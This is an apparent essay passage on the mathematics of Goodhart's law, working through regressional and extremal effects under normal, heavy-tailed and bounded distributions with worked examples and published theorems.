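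Garrabrant agreed that many failures outside the training data have nothing to do with Goodhart. For example, Maier and colleagues mention that an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with foliage may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. The classifier fails because it has met a new kind of picture, not because anyone has pushed a proxy to an extreme. Garrabrant calls a failure Goodhart's when the new situation differs from the old one because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because somebody optimised it, both of which are true of sugar.

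This seems a good answer, because if we dropped such cases, we would need another name for a failure that optimisation causes and that fits the usual wordings of the law very well. In the sugar example, the measure does stop being a good measure, and the regularity does collapse. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* bases its case against the regressional effect on these same wordings, so that case supports keeping the extremal one. The sweetener raises sweetness by a route that does not involve calories, so it fits the definition of causal Goodhart more closely.

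Another commenter accepted the examples but suggested that they really illustrated "nonlinear Goodhart". People observe a relationship only near current values, and they treat it as a straight line because any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough range. The commenter imagined basketball players 170, 180, 190 and 200 centimetres tall, with ability ratings of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. These ratings already depart from a straight line, since the last ten centimetres add 0.3 and each earlier step adds 0.2. But players of 220 centimetres are so scarce that nobody can tell whether ability is still increasing at that height. The commenter distinguished this from regressional Goodhart, where the confusion comes from noise.

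The suggested name suits model insufficiency, and the commenter explains well why people settle for straight lines. It suits the whole category less well, for two reasons. First, a relationship can be nonlinear without causing harm. If the goal were the square of a positive proxy, a straight line would predict it badly at high values, but the option with the highest proxy would still be the best. Second, the argument from smooth curves does not cover a sudden change of regime. The ratings in the commenter's example bend upwards, so even someone who had fitted the curve perfectly between 170 and 200 centimetres would have expected Wadlow, at 272, to be a superb player.

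## Why only the regressional effect appears in correlated normal variables

Wadlow was tall for a different reason from other tall men, so the rule learned from ordinary players fails for him. In a jointly normal population, options with a very high proxy come about in the same way as options with a moderately high one, so a rule learned from typical options stays exact however strong the selection. Only the regressional effect remains, in which the proxy overstates the goal by an amount that grows as the proxy rises.

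### One rule for every proxy value

Suppose we measure the proxy U and the goal V in standard deviations from their averages, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ (rho) be their correlation. As in the exam example, the part of the goal unrelated to the proxy, R = V − ρU, is independent of U. Its variance is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². Since V = ρU + R, fixing U at u fixes ρU at ρu and does not change the distribution of R.

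So among options with any given proxy value u, the goal is normal with mean ρu and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.8, options with a proxy of 1 have an average goal of 0.8, and options with a proxy of 5 have an average goal of 4. In both groups the goal has a standard deviation of 0.6. (In the exam example, 0.8 was the slope in marks and the correlation was 0.89. Here the variables are in standard deviations, so the slope equals the correlation.)

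Someone who had studied only options with proxy values between −1 and 1 would therefore correctly predict the average goal at a proxy value of 5, so there is no extremal effect. The regressional effect remains, because the slope is below 1, which makes the average goal fall short of the proxy by (1 − ρ)u, and because the scatter stays at 0.6.

When a sum of normal variables is large, the most likely share contributed by each variable is the same however large the sum is. In the exam example, the most likely way to score 30 marks above average is to have 24 marks of extra knowledge and 6 of luck. The most likely way to score 60 above average is to have 48 of extra knowledge and 12 of luck. The proportions stay the same because, for both knowledge and luck, the logarithm of the bell curve falls with the square of the distance from the average.

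Garrabrant spoke of a multivariate normal distribution, which can have any number of dimensions, but the extra dimensions change little. If a university combines several jointly normal test results into one weighted score, that score and the goal are also jointly normal, so the argument above still applies. If it averages two exams that each have a correlation of 0.8 with knowledge and have independent errors, the average has a correlation of 0.88 with knowledge, and the scatter falls from 0.6 to 0.47. More exams would shrink the regressional effect further and would not create an extremal one.

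Nor does it matter whether the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then the average goal among options above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If both quantities are measured from their averages, the average goal at a single proxy value u is exactly u times the same fraction. When c = 0, this is the shrinkage formula.

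If the covariance is negative enough, the mark understates the best candidates. Suppose examiners mark strong candidates harshly and weak ones leniently, so that a = 100, b = 25 and c = −30. The fraction is then 70/65, or about 1.08, and a candidate who scores 30 above average deserves about 32 above average. The university still loses something by selecting on the mark, because the correlation between mark and knowledge is only 0.87 and some of the wrong people get in.

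Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. This makes a + c positive, but it is stricter than necessary, since the goal rises with the proxy whenever the two are positively correlated. If they are negatively correlated, high proxy scores go with low values of the goal among ordinary options too, and nobody would have chosen such a proxy.

### What a wider search gains

Best-of-k selection shows the size of the effect. Choosing by U does not affect R, so R averages zero among the winners, and their average goal is ρ times their average proxy. The winner's average proxy has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 · ln ln k + 0.942)⁴ for up to 100 million options. This is within 0.005 of the figures below.

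| Options compared | Average proxy of the winner | Average goal of the winner (ρ = 0.8) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

The goal keeps rising, but each further gain requires searching many more options. Going from a thousand options to a million adds 1.30 to the goal. The shortfall triples between the top and bottom rows, but it is always a fifth of the proxy.

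The proxy and the goal have the same distribution, so the highest goal value among a million options also averages 4.86. The shortfall of 0.97 is therefore also the average gap in goal value between the option that scores highest on the proxy and the best option available.

### Why the two winners part company

This also explains why the option with the highest proxy value is less likely to have the highest goal value as the number of options grows. With ten options, its goal value must exceed its expected value by about 0.31, or half a standard deviation of the scatter, to match the typical best goal value. The required excess rises to about 1.1 standard deviations with a thousand options and about 1.6 with a million, while the scatter stays the same size.

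Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula for the chance that one of k options has both the highest proxy value and the highest goal value. They were studying whether a single storm had caused the record rainfall at several weather stations, which is the same problem. An option with proxy u and goal v is highest on both if the other k − 1 options are all below it on both. This has probability F(u, v) to the power k − 1, where F(u, v) is the chance that a random option is below it on both. The chance that any option is highest on both is k times the average of this probability over all possible options. For ρ = 0.8, it is roughly 50 per cent with ten options, 20 per cent with a thousand and 8 per cent with a million.

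The chance of a double win does go to zero, because the two maxima become independent in the limit, but it falls slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of record values, reports simulations in which even odds require a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 options and 0.91 with 100. The page also states that the chance approaches 1/k, and that a double win among a million options is nearly impossible even at a correlation of 0.95. Both statements are too strong. For a million options at that correlation, the formula gives a chance of about one in three.

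*Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) describes a coefficient η (eta) for how quickly joint extremes become rare. The chance that an option is in the top 1/t on both measures shrinks roughly like t to the power −1/η. For independent measures η is 1/2, which gives t⁻². *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) notes that a related coefficient equals 2η − 1, and for a normal pair this coefficient is the correlation ρ. So a correlation of 0.8 means η = 0.9. Among k options, the expected number in the top 1/k on both measures then falls like k to the power −1/9. By that rule k must grow 512-fold to halve the expected number, though a logarithmic factor makes the true decline somewhat faster.

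### The correlation among the selected

Another symptom looks more alarming. Among the selected options, proxy and goal become nearly uncorrelated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this as their Theorem 2. They assume a normal goal and an independent normal error, and write ε² for the variance of the error divided by that of the goal. As the selected top fraction α shrinks, the correlation inside it approaches

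1 / (ε · √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

The square root approximates the selection threshold in standard deviations, so the correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold. An overall correlation of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.75. The formula is accurate only for very small fractions. For one option in a million, it gives 0.28 and the exact value is 0.24, so the table uses exact values.

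| Options selected by proxy | Average goal | Correlation inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| Top one in a million | 3.96 | 0.24 |

The goal rises with each row of the table while the correlation falls. The correlation weakens because the range of proxy values narrows, as it did among the university's top candidates. In the top 1 per cent, the proxy has a standard deviation of only 0.31, so differences in proxy shift the expected goal by about 0.25, much less than the scatter of 0.6.

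El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation falls extremely slowly. In this example, one would have to select about one option in 10³⁸ to bring it down to 0.1. They also offer a rough rule that selection is safe as long as α is larger than exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a correlation of 0.99, that permits selecting one option in 50 billion, but for 0.8 it permits nothing stricter than the top 41 per cent. That is far too cautious if one cares about the goal, which is still rising at one in a million, so the correlation inside the group is of little use here for deciding when to stop.

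Majka and El-Mhamdi add a category called benign Goodhart for this situation, in which the correlation tends to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum. The name fits, but the category overlaps with their formal definition of "no Goodhart", which requires a correlation that stays above zero and a goal that rises to its maximum. The normal case meets both definitions, because its correlation is positive at every finite threshold and zero only in the limit.

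### Splitting the shortfall in two

Garrabrant's post gives no formula for telling the two effects apart in a mixed case, but simple bookkeeping does it. Let m(u) be the rule someone has fitted in the typical region, that is, the average goal they expect at proxy value u. Then

u − E[V | U = u] = [u − m(u)] + [m(u) − E[V | U = u]].

The left side is the total shortfall. The regressional part, u − m(u), is the overestimate already visible among ordinary options. The extremal part, m(u) − E[V | U = u], is the error in the learned rule. For jointly normal variables, m(u) and E[V | U = u] both equal ρu, so the regressional part is (1 − ρ)u and the extremal part is zero.

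The split requires the proxy and goal to be on a common scale, and its result depends on the region and the kind of rule chosen. In the sugar example, someone who fitted a parabola instead of a straight line would find no extremal part, given clean data. This seems right, because an extremal failure is a failure of what somebody has learned, and that person would have learned more. The extremal part can also be negative, as it would be for basketball players whose ability rises faster with height than a straight line predicts.

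The proxy and goal must be jointly normal, and an artificial example shows why it isn't enough for each to be normal on its own. Let the proxy U be standard normal. Let the goal V equal U when U lies between −2.5 and 2.5, and −U otherwise. Because the standard normal distribution is symmetric about zero, V is also standard normal, and its correlation with U is 0.80. The pair therefore has the same two bell curves and the same correlation as the running example. The proxy equals the goal for nearly 99 per cent of options, but for the one option in 160 with a proxy above 2.5, the goal is as far below zero as the proxy is above it.

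Here m(u) = u, so the regressional part is zero. At u = 3 the extremal part is 6. The pair is not jointly normal, because U + V is exactly zero for more than 1 per cent of options, and a bell curve gives no single value a positive probability. An admissions office would not have detected this by checking that marks and knowledge each had a bell shape and computing their correlation.

### Garrabrant's circle

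Garrabrant's example of the extremal effect starts from the correlated normal distribution and keeps only the points with U² + V² < n, for some large n. A wide enough search finds a point close to (√n, 0), where U is largest and V is zero. His post mistakenly places this point near U = n, V = 0, but the circle has radius √n.

With a radius of 3 and ρ = 0.8, the goal at a given u can lie only between −√(9 − u²) and √(9 − u²). Its distribution is the normal curve centred on 0.8u, truncated at those limits.

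| Proxy, u | Average goal | Regressional part | Extremal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2.1 | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 2.5 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |

At u = 1 the circle makes no visible difference. At u = 2.5 the rule predicts a goal of 2, but the circle limits the goal to 1.66, so every option falls well short of the prediction. The average goal peaks near u = 2.1 and then drops. The regressional part still grows by a fifth of a unit for each unit of u, and the extremal part overtakes it somewhere between u = 2.1 and u = 2.5.

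Only about one option in 130 has a proxy above 2.1, so a search through about a hundred options does well. About one in a million has a proxy above 2.9, and a search wide enough to find one yields an average goal of less than 0.6. A search through only ten options does better, because it reaches a proxy of roughly 1.5, where the goal averages about 1.2. The overall correlation barely reflects any of this, since the circle removes less than 3 per cent of the original distribution and lowers the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.77.

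### It depends on the shape of the boundary

It would be natural to conclude that limits cause the trouble, and that the normal distribution escapes because it has none. A different cut shows otherwise. The contours of a correlated normal distribution, along which all points are equally likely, are tilted ovals. Suppose we cut along one of these instead and keep the points with

U² + (V − ρU)² / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 9.

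The proxy still cannot exceed 3. But at each u, the permitted goal values now lie symmetrically around ρu, so the cut removes as much above the average as below it, and the average stays at ρu. The option with the highest possible proxy has U = 3 and V = 2.4, as the rule from the middle of the distribution predicts. The extremal part is zero everywhere, but the regressional part remains because a different option, with V = 3 and U = 2.4, has the highest possible goal value.

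Other boundaries do less harm than the circle, whose edge curves back towards V = 0 at the high proxy values where the correlation predicts a high V. A cap on the proxy alone, such as removing every candidate with a mark above 100, does not change the distribution of the goal at any remaining proxy value. A cap on the goal alone does create an extremal part. If no option can have a goal above 2, the average goal is 1.64 at a proxy of 3 and 1.84 at a proxy of 5, where the rule predicts 2.4 and 4. But the average goal never falls as the proxy rises, so the option with the highest proxy remains the best choice.

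### Heavy tails with the same straight line

Thin tails also don't explain why only the regressional effect appears in the normal case. The bivariate t distribution resembles the normal but has much heavier tails. One way to produce it is to draw a correlated normal pair and divide both numbers by the same random quantity, which is occasionally close to zero and then makes both of them huge. The smaller the distribution's degrees of freedom, ν (nu), the heavier its tails. For ν = 3, a proxy value of 10 is 5.8 standard deviations above average. About one option in a thousand scores that high, compared with roughly one in 250 million under a normal distribution.

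Ding (2016), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution*, gives a short proof that when two variables jointly follow a t distribution and one is known, the other also follows a t distribution, centred on the same straight line as in the normal case. With ρ = 0.8, options with a proxy value of 10 have an average goal value of 8. There is no extremal effect, because the linear relationship in the middle of the distribution holds exactly at the extremes.

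Ding shows that the scatter does widen as the known value becomes more extreme. For ν = 3, the goal's standard deviation around the line is about 0.85 when the proxy is 1 and 4.3 when it is 10. A scout in such a population would be right on average about the most extreme candidates but often badly wrong about individual ones.

In the heavy-tailed population, the correlation among the selected settles at about 0.69 instead of tending to zero as it does in the normal one, because the range of selected proxies widens along with the scatter. The chance of a double win also settles above zero. By those two measures the heavy-tailed population looks better than the normal one, although the line relating the average goal to the proxy is the same in both.

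The t distribution, the normal distribution and the normal distribution cut along its own contour all have contours that are tilted ovals of the same shape, so at any proxy value an option is as likely to lie a given distance above the line as below it. This symmetry keeps the average on the line, so Garrabrant's observation holds well beyond his normal example. However, the observation requires goal and error to become large together. An independent heavy-tailed error can become huge without the goal becoming large too, which is how *Catastrophic Goodhart* gets its far worse results.

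### Is one a special case of the other?

The reader who asked Garrabrant whether extremal Goodhart is just a special case of regressional Goodhart was thinking of the oval cloud of points that Lewis's essay uses to illustrate the diverging tails. In that cloud, the point furthest to the right is not the highest. The reader wondered whether the extremal effect is what happens when the oval is a circle.

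A circular cloud is different from Garrabrant's circle, which is a boundary laid over a cloud that is still tilted. If the cloud itself is circular, the correlation is zero. The rule learned in the middle then correctly predicts an average goal of zero at every proxy value. Selection achieves nothing, but the whole shortfall is regressional. With Garrabrant's circle, the rule learned in the middle predicts a gain that the boundary makes impossible.

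Garrabrant answered that extremal Goodhart is not a special case of regressional Goodhart, but that the two cannot be completely separated because the regressional effect is always present. The examples support his first claim. Jointly normal variables show only the regressional effect, the pair that flips at 2.5 shows only the extremal effect, and the circle shows both.

The second half depends on how broadly one reads Garrabrant's definition. In the flipped pair, the error is 2u for every option above 2.5, so selecting a high proxy also selects this error. On a broad reading, every shortfall is therefore regressional, and the reader was right. On a narrower reading, the regressional part is only what the rule from the typical region predicts. That reading means dropping Garrabrant's "always", but it separates error that one can estimate using ordinary options from error that those options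 may not reveal.

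## Independent errors with heavy tails

If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, a few options get very high proxy values from error alone, and someone who selects strongly enough on the proxy will pick almost only those options.

Suppose a foundation ranks grant proposals by their estimated benefit. Most estimates are slightly off, but now and then somebody types a number into the wrong cell of a spreadsheet and adds an amount unrelated to the proposal. If the foundation compares twenty proposals, it will probably fund a good one. If it compares a million, proposals inflated by typing errors will fill the top of its list. Because these errors happen to poor proposals as often as to good ones, the foundation's choice will be no better, on average, than a proposal drawn at random.

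### One large cause or two moderate ones

Normal variables avoid this because a high proxy value is then a compromise between goal and error, as in the exam example. Heavier tails can remove the compromise. Suppose the densities of V and X, which measure how common each value is, both fall off like exp(−|x|^c). With c = 2 this is a bell curve, and a smaller c gives a heavier tail. The density of the combination "goal v and error s − v" is then proportional to

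exp(−(v^c + (s − v)^c)),

so the likeliest way to reach a total of s is the one that makes v^c + (s − v)^c smallest.

For c = 2 and a total of 6, an even split gives 9 + 9 = 18, while putting everything on one side gives 36, so the even split is e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as likely. For c = ½ and a total of 100, an even split gives 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1, while putting everything on one side gives 10, so the one-sided split is about 63 times as likely. The change comes at c = 1, where every split is equally likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* states more generally that when two independent heavy-tailed variables have a large sum, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme.

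The goal then depends on which of the two was extreme. If V and X have the same distribution, each is the extreme one half the time, and an option with a proxy of 100 has an expected goal of 50. The average would be the same if V and X each contributed about 50, but here most individual options have goals near 0 or near 100.

A small advantage for the error upsets this balance. Let c = ½ again, but let V be half as spread out as X, so that a goal of 100 is as rare as an error of 200. The probability that the goal supplies a total of s now falls roughly as e^(−√(2s)), while the probability that the error does falls roughly as e^(−√s). The odds against the goal therefore grow roughly as e^(0.41√s), which is faster than s itself, so the rare options with a huge goal add less and less to the average. As s increases, the expected goal returns to its mean before selection. With normal variables,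 the same difference in spread would only have changed the shares of the total that come from the goal and the error.

### Why it cannot get worse than no selection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its title from this outcome, in which unlimited selection on the proxy leaves the goal no better than no selection would. The title echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill when it learns a new one. "Catastrophic" is a strong word here, because a return to the starting point is the worst that can happen as long as the error is independent of the goal.

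To see why, suppose the university admits everyone with a mark of at least t, and consider only the candidates whose error is +8. They get in if their knowledge is at least t − 8. Turning away the less knowledgeable ones cannot lower the group's average. And because errors are independent of knowledge, the group had the same average knowledge as everyone else to begin with. In symbols,

E[V | U ≥ t, X = x] = E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V].

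This is true for every error x, so it is also true of all the admitted candidates together.

Best-of-k selection has the same guarantee. A candidate wins if their knowledge exceeds the best rival mark minus their own error. Again, this threshold doesn't depend on the candidate's knowledge, so learning that they won can't lower our estimate of it.

The guarantee only compares selection with no selection, so strong selection may do no better than mild selection. The guarantee also no longer applies if the size of the error depends on the goal.

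### A case worked through

Let the goal V be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let the error be at least 0.1, and let it exceed any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)³. The error averages 0.15, and only one option in a thousand has an error above 1. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.96, which is higher than the exam's 0.89.

If the threshold m is at least 1.1, an option with goal v needs an error of at least m − v to pass, so it passes with probability (0.1/(m − v))³. The average goal among the options that pass is the average of v weighted by these probabilities:

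E[V | U ≥ m] = ∫₀¹ v(m − v)⁻³ dv / ∫₀¹ (m − v)⁻³ dv = m / (2m − 1).

| Options kept | Threshold m | Average goal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Top half | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Top 10% | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Top 5% | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 89,000 | 5 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1.2 million | 11 | 0.52 | 15.7 |

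The average goal peaks at 0.924, when the selection keeps slightly under 8 per cent of the options. Keeping one option in 560 gives about the same average goal as keeping the top half. As m grows, m/(2m − 1) approaches ½, the average goal across all options.

The gain shrinks as m rises because the weights become more equal. At m = 1.1, the best possible option is certain to pass and the worst passes with probability (1/11)³, so the best is 1,331 times as likely to pass. At m = 11, the best option needs an error of 10 and the worst needs an error of 11. Errors that large are almost equally rare, so the best option is only 1.33 times as likely to pass.

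### When the gain disappears

Theorem 5 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this happens for a wide class of distributions. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that the tails satisfy two conditions.

1. The error is subexponential. This means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
2. The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. This means that for some p above 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

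Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows.

Under the first condition, when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge by itself. The limit is 2 because either error could be the huge one. Power laws satisfy this condition, as do the lognormal distribution and tails like exp(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. For normal errors the ratio grows without bound, because two moderately large errors are far more common than a single huge one.

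The proof compares options with different goal values by their probability of passing the threshold t. An option with goal value v passes with probability P(X > t − v), and dividing this by P(X > t) gives its weight relative to an option with goal value 0. The proof then uses a boundary h that grows slowly with t, and divides the goal values into four ranges.

1. Goals below −h are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than usual. They contribute almost nothing.
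2. Between −h and h, the error's tail is so flat that all weights are close to 1. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of goals in this range as it was.
3. Between h and t − h, the goal and the error must both be large. The tail conditions make this so rare that the contribution vanishes, even though each such option may have a goal of nearly t.
4. Above t − h, the goal reaches the threshold nearly by itself. Each such option adds about t to the total, but the goal's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, so this contribution vanishes too.

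Only the second range is left, and it ends up containing nearly all of V's original distribution.

The fourth step explains why the goal's tail must be lighter by more than a linear factor. Suppose P(V > t) falls like t^−3.5 and P(X > t) like t^−3. At a threshold of 10,000, only about one selected option in a hundred is selected because of its high goal value. Those options have goal values of around 10,000 or more, so together they add more than 100 to the average. The average goal value therefore grows without limit as the threshold rises, although nearly every option is selected because of its error. That average might satisfy a buyer who takes thousands of options at once, but somebody who can take only one will almost certainly be disappointed.

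### When the goal keeps growing

Theorem 6 gives conditions for the opposite result. Again V and X are independent and V has a finite mean, but now V has no upper bound, and

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

Then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. Normal errors satisfy the condition. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 3 is about 17 times rarer than one above 2, and an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4. Each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor, so higher proxy values increasingly require a high goal value.

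The proof compares two groups of options for an arbitrary level c. Options with a goal value below c need an error of more than t − c to pass the threshold, while for those with a goal value above c + 1, an error of t − c − 1 is enough. By the condition on X, the first group's chance of passing becomes negligible relative to the second's as t grows. The few low options that still pass cannot lower the overall average much, because under independence selection only raises the average within their group. The overall average therefore eventually exceeds c. Since this holds for every c, the average grows without bound as t increases.

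The theorem assumes nothing about V's tail, so the goal keeps growing even when its tail is much lighter than the error's, though the growth may be extremely slow.

Neither theorem covers exponential errors. If P(X > x) = exp(−λx), this probability falls by the same factor with each unit increase in x. Selection then weights each goal value v by exp(λv), and once the threshold is high enough, raising it further does not change the distribution of selected goal values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ = 10, the average goal reaches 0.90 when the selection keeps the top 10 per cent, and stays there under stronger selection.

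The average goal can also level off when the goal is unbounded. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of V approaches 1, one standard deviation above its mean, as the threshold rises. Exponential tails count as light, so a light-tailed error does not by itself guarantee unlimited gains from a higher threshold.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on best-of-k selection, brings the three outcomes together for goals with an upper limit. It looks at how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. This slope measures how much more plausible an explanation of a high score becomes if it attributes one more unit of the score to the goal and one less to the error.

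| Error | Slope at very large errors | Limit of the average goal, for V spread evenly over 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | 1 |
| Exponential with λ = 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Power law | Falls to 0 | 0.50 |

If the error follows a power law, an enormous error is only slightly more likely than one that is a unit larger. A huge score then carries no information about the goal.

### Weak, strong and catastrophic

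El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same problem using the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, which corresponds to a correlation near zero, and strong when it is harmful, which corresponds to a negative correlation. The exponential error gives a weak law, since proxy and goal become exactly uncorrelated once the average goal stops rising.

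For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, they prove that the correlation turns negative and then approaches zero as selection tightens. For technical reasons, their theorem does not cover the exponent used in the worked case, but a direct calculation gives the same pattern. The correlation is 0.96 among all options, −0.30 among the top 5 per cent and −0.11 among the top 1 in 2,700.

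The correlation is negative, even though the error is independent of the goal, because power-law errors overshoot a higher minimum by more on average. In the worked case, an error that must exceed some value y averages 1.5y. At a threshold of 2, an option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 1. Its error averages 1.5, so its proxy averages 2.5. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2, which averages 3, so its proxy averages 3. Among the options that pass, the worse one therefore tends to have the higher score. Exponential errors overshoot every minimum by the same average amount, so they give a correlation of zero.

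El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let the goal follow a power law. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the selected tends to 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stronger. If the error has the heavier tail, they report a negative correlation, but their formula gives one only if the exponents differ by more than 1. For smaller differences, the constant they describe as positive is negative. With this correction, their condition for a negative correlation agrees with the more-than-linear condition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

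A heavy-tailed goal can also delay the failure until selection is stricter. In one of their examples, the density of the goal falls with an exponent of 7 and that of the error with an exponent of 3.5, and the error is tiny compared with the goal under ordinary conditions. The strong form appears only when selection keeps about one option in four million.

They could not solve the case of a lognormal error and a bounded goal. Their numerical calculations suggest that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary. A lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail, so by Theorem 5 the average must eventually return to its starting value.

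The definitions have since changed. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and call the law "weak" if the average goal merely stays below its maximum. The fall from 0.92 to 0.5 in the worked case is therefore strong by the 2024 definition, weak by the 2025 one and catastrophic in the terms of Kwa and his co-authors.

### How far out the limit lies

These theorems concern unlimited selection, but real searches are finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* includes a simulation that draws independent goal and error values from various distributions and picks the option with the highest sum from up to 65,536 options. Whenever the error has a standard deviation, the goal's is twice as large. With normal errors, the winner's goal value kept rising as the number of options grew. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first, then began to fall after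 about a hundred to a thousand options in five of six combinations. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably raised the goal value. Each result averages only 100 trials, so the peak positions are approximate.

One of the five declines does not fit Theorem 5, although the paper presents the results as consistent with it. Large lognormal errors become rare faster than any power law, so a t-distributed goal eventually has the heavier tail and should dominate the error in the limit. With the usual lognormal shape, this would show only in searches over more than 10⁴⁰ options, so the decline is the relevant result for smaller searches.

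Gui and colleagues found the reverse discrepancy, where the theory predicts a decline that no feasible search would reveal. They simulated a goal spread evenly over a fixed range, with errors of different shapes at six levels of correlation, and picked the best of up to 512 options. When the errors had t distributions with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the goal eventually declined at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the theory also predicts a decline, the goal was still rising at 512 options.

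All of these t distributions are heavy-tailed, so the gain must eventually vanish in every case, but at very different speeds. For ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain shrinks roughly as k^(−1/ν), where k is the number of options. At k = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. A higher correlation delayed and softened the downturn but did not prevent it. Knowing only that the errors are heavy-tailed is therefore a poor guide to how widely one may search. We also need to know how heavy the tail is and how large the errors are to begin with.

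### When a higher score is always better news

Someone who wants to take the option with the highest proxy value needs the average goal value never to fall as the proxy value rises, which a favourable limit alone does not guarantee. The condition for this is that the error's density is log-concave, meaning that a graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. Normal, uniform and exponential densities are log-concave, but power-law, t and lognormal densities are not.

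Gui and colleagues prove that, for independent errors with a well-behaved density, log-concavity of that density is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that E[V | U = u] never falls as u rises, whatever the distribution of the goal within its range. If the density is not log-concave, there is some goal with just two possible values for which a higher score somewhere means a lower expected value of the goal.

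The reason is visible when the goal can take only two values, a and a larger one, b. Let f be the logarithm of the error's density. At a score of s, the odds in favour of b are the original odds multiplied by

exp(f(s − b) − f(s − a)).

These odds rise with s as long as f has a higher slope at s − b than at s − a. Since s − b is the smaller of the two errors, this holds everywhere if the slope of f never increases, which is what log-concavity means.

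Suppose the goal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is the one from the worked case. The odds that the goal is 1 are 14,641 to 1 at a score of 1.1, 16 to 1 at a score of 2, and about 1.5 to 1 at a score of 11. A buyer should therefore much prefer the option that scored 1.1, even though its score is the lowest.

Log-concave errors always have light tails, but a light tail isn't enough to ensure that a higher proxy score means a higher expected true value. Suppose exam candidates deserve between 50 and 60 marks, and half the scripts go to an examiner who adds ten by mistake. The error is never more than ten, so it has no heavy tail. Yet a candidate who gets 59 deserves 59, while one who gets 61 deserves 51. The error isn't log-concave, because its distribution has two separate peaks and a log-concave density can have only one.

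If the error is log-concave, taking the maximum never does worse on average than stopping at a lower score, though it may do no better, as the exponential case shows. If the error is not log-concave, taking the maximum may still work for a particular goal, but we can't be sure without knowing the goal's distribution.

### Regressional or extremal?

Kwa and his co-authors assumed independence because they wanted to study the regressional effect. Their setup fits Garrabrant's definition of that effect, since the proxy is the goal plus noise. Every option in the worked case draws its error from the same distribution, whether its goal value is 0 or 1, so nothing about the options themselves changes at the top, unlike in Wadlow's case.

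But the gain is no longer completely lost when the goal and error are normally distributed, and Garrabrant identified the extremal effect by its disappearance in that case. He also considered the regressional effect benign because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, which is not true here.

Someone who learned how the goal relates to the proxy from ordinary options would also make poor predictions about extreme ones. For proxy values between 0.5 and 1.1 in the worked case, the average goal is the proxy minus 0.15, to within 0.005. At a proxy of 2, this rule gives a goal of 1.85, but the actual average is 0.71. The average goal is therefore 1.29 below the proxy, and splitting this shortfall as before gives a regressional part of 0.15 and an extremal part of 1.14. A forecaster who knew that no goal exceeds 1 would cap the prediction there, reducing the extremal part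 to 0.29. Even this forecaster would expect options with a proxy of 2 to be the best available, but they are worse on average than options with a proxy of 1, whose goal averages 0.85.

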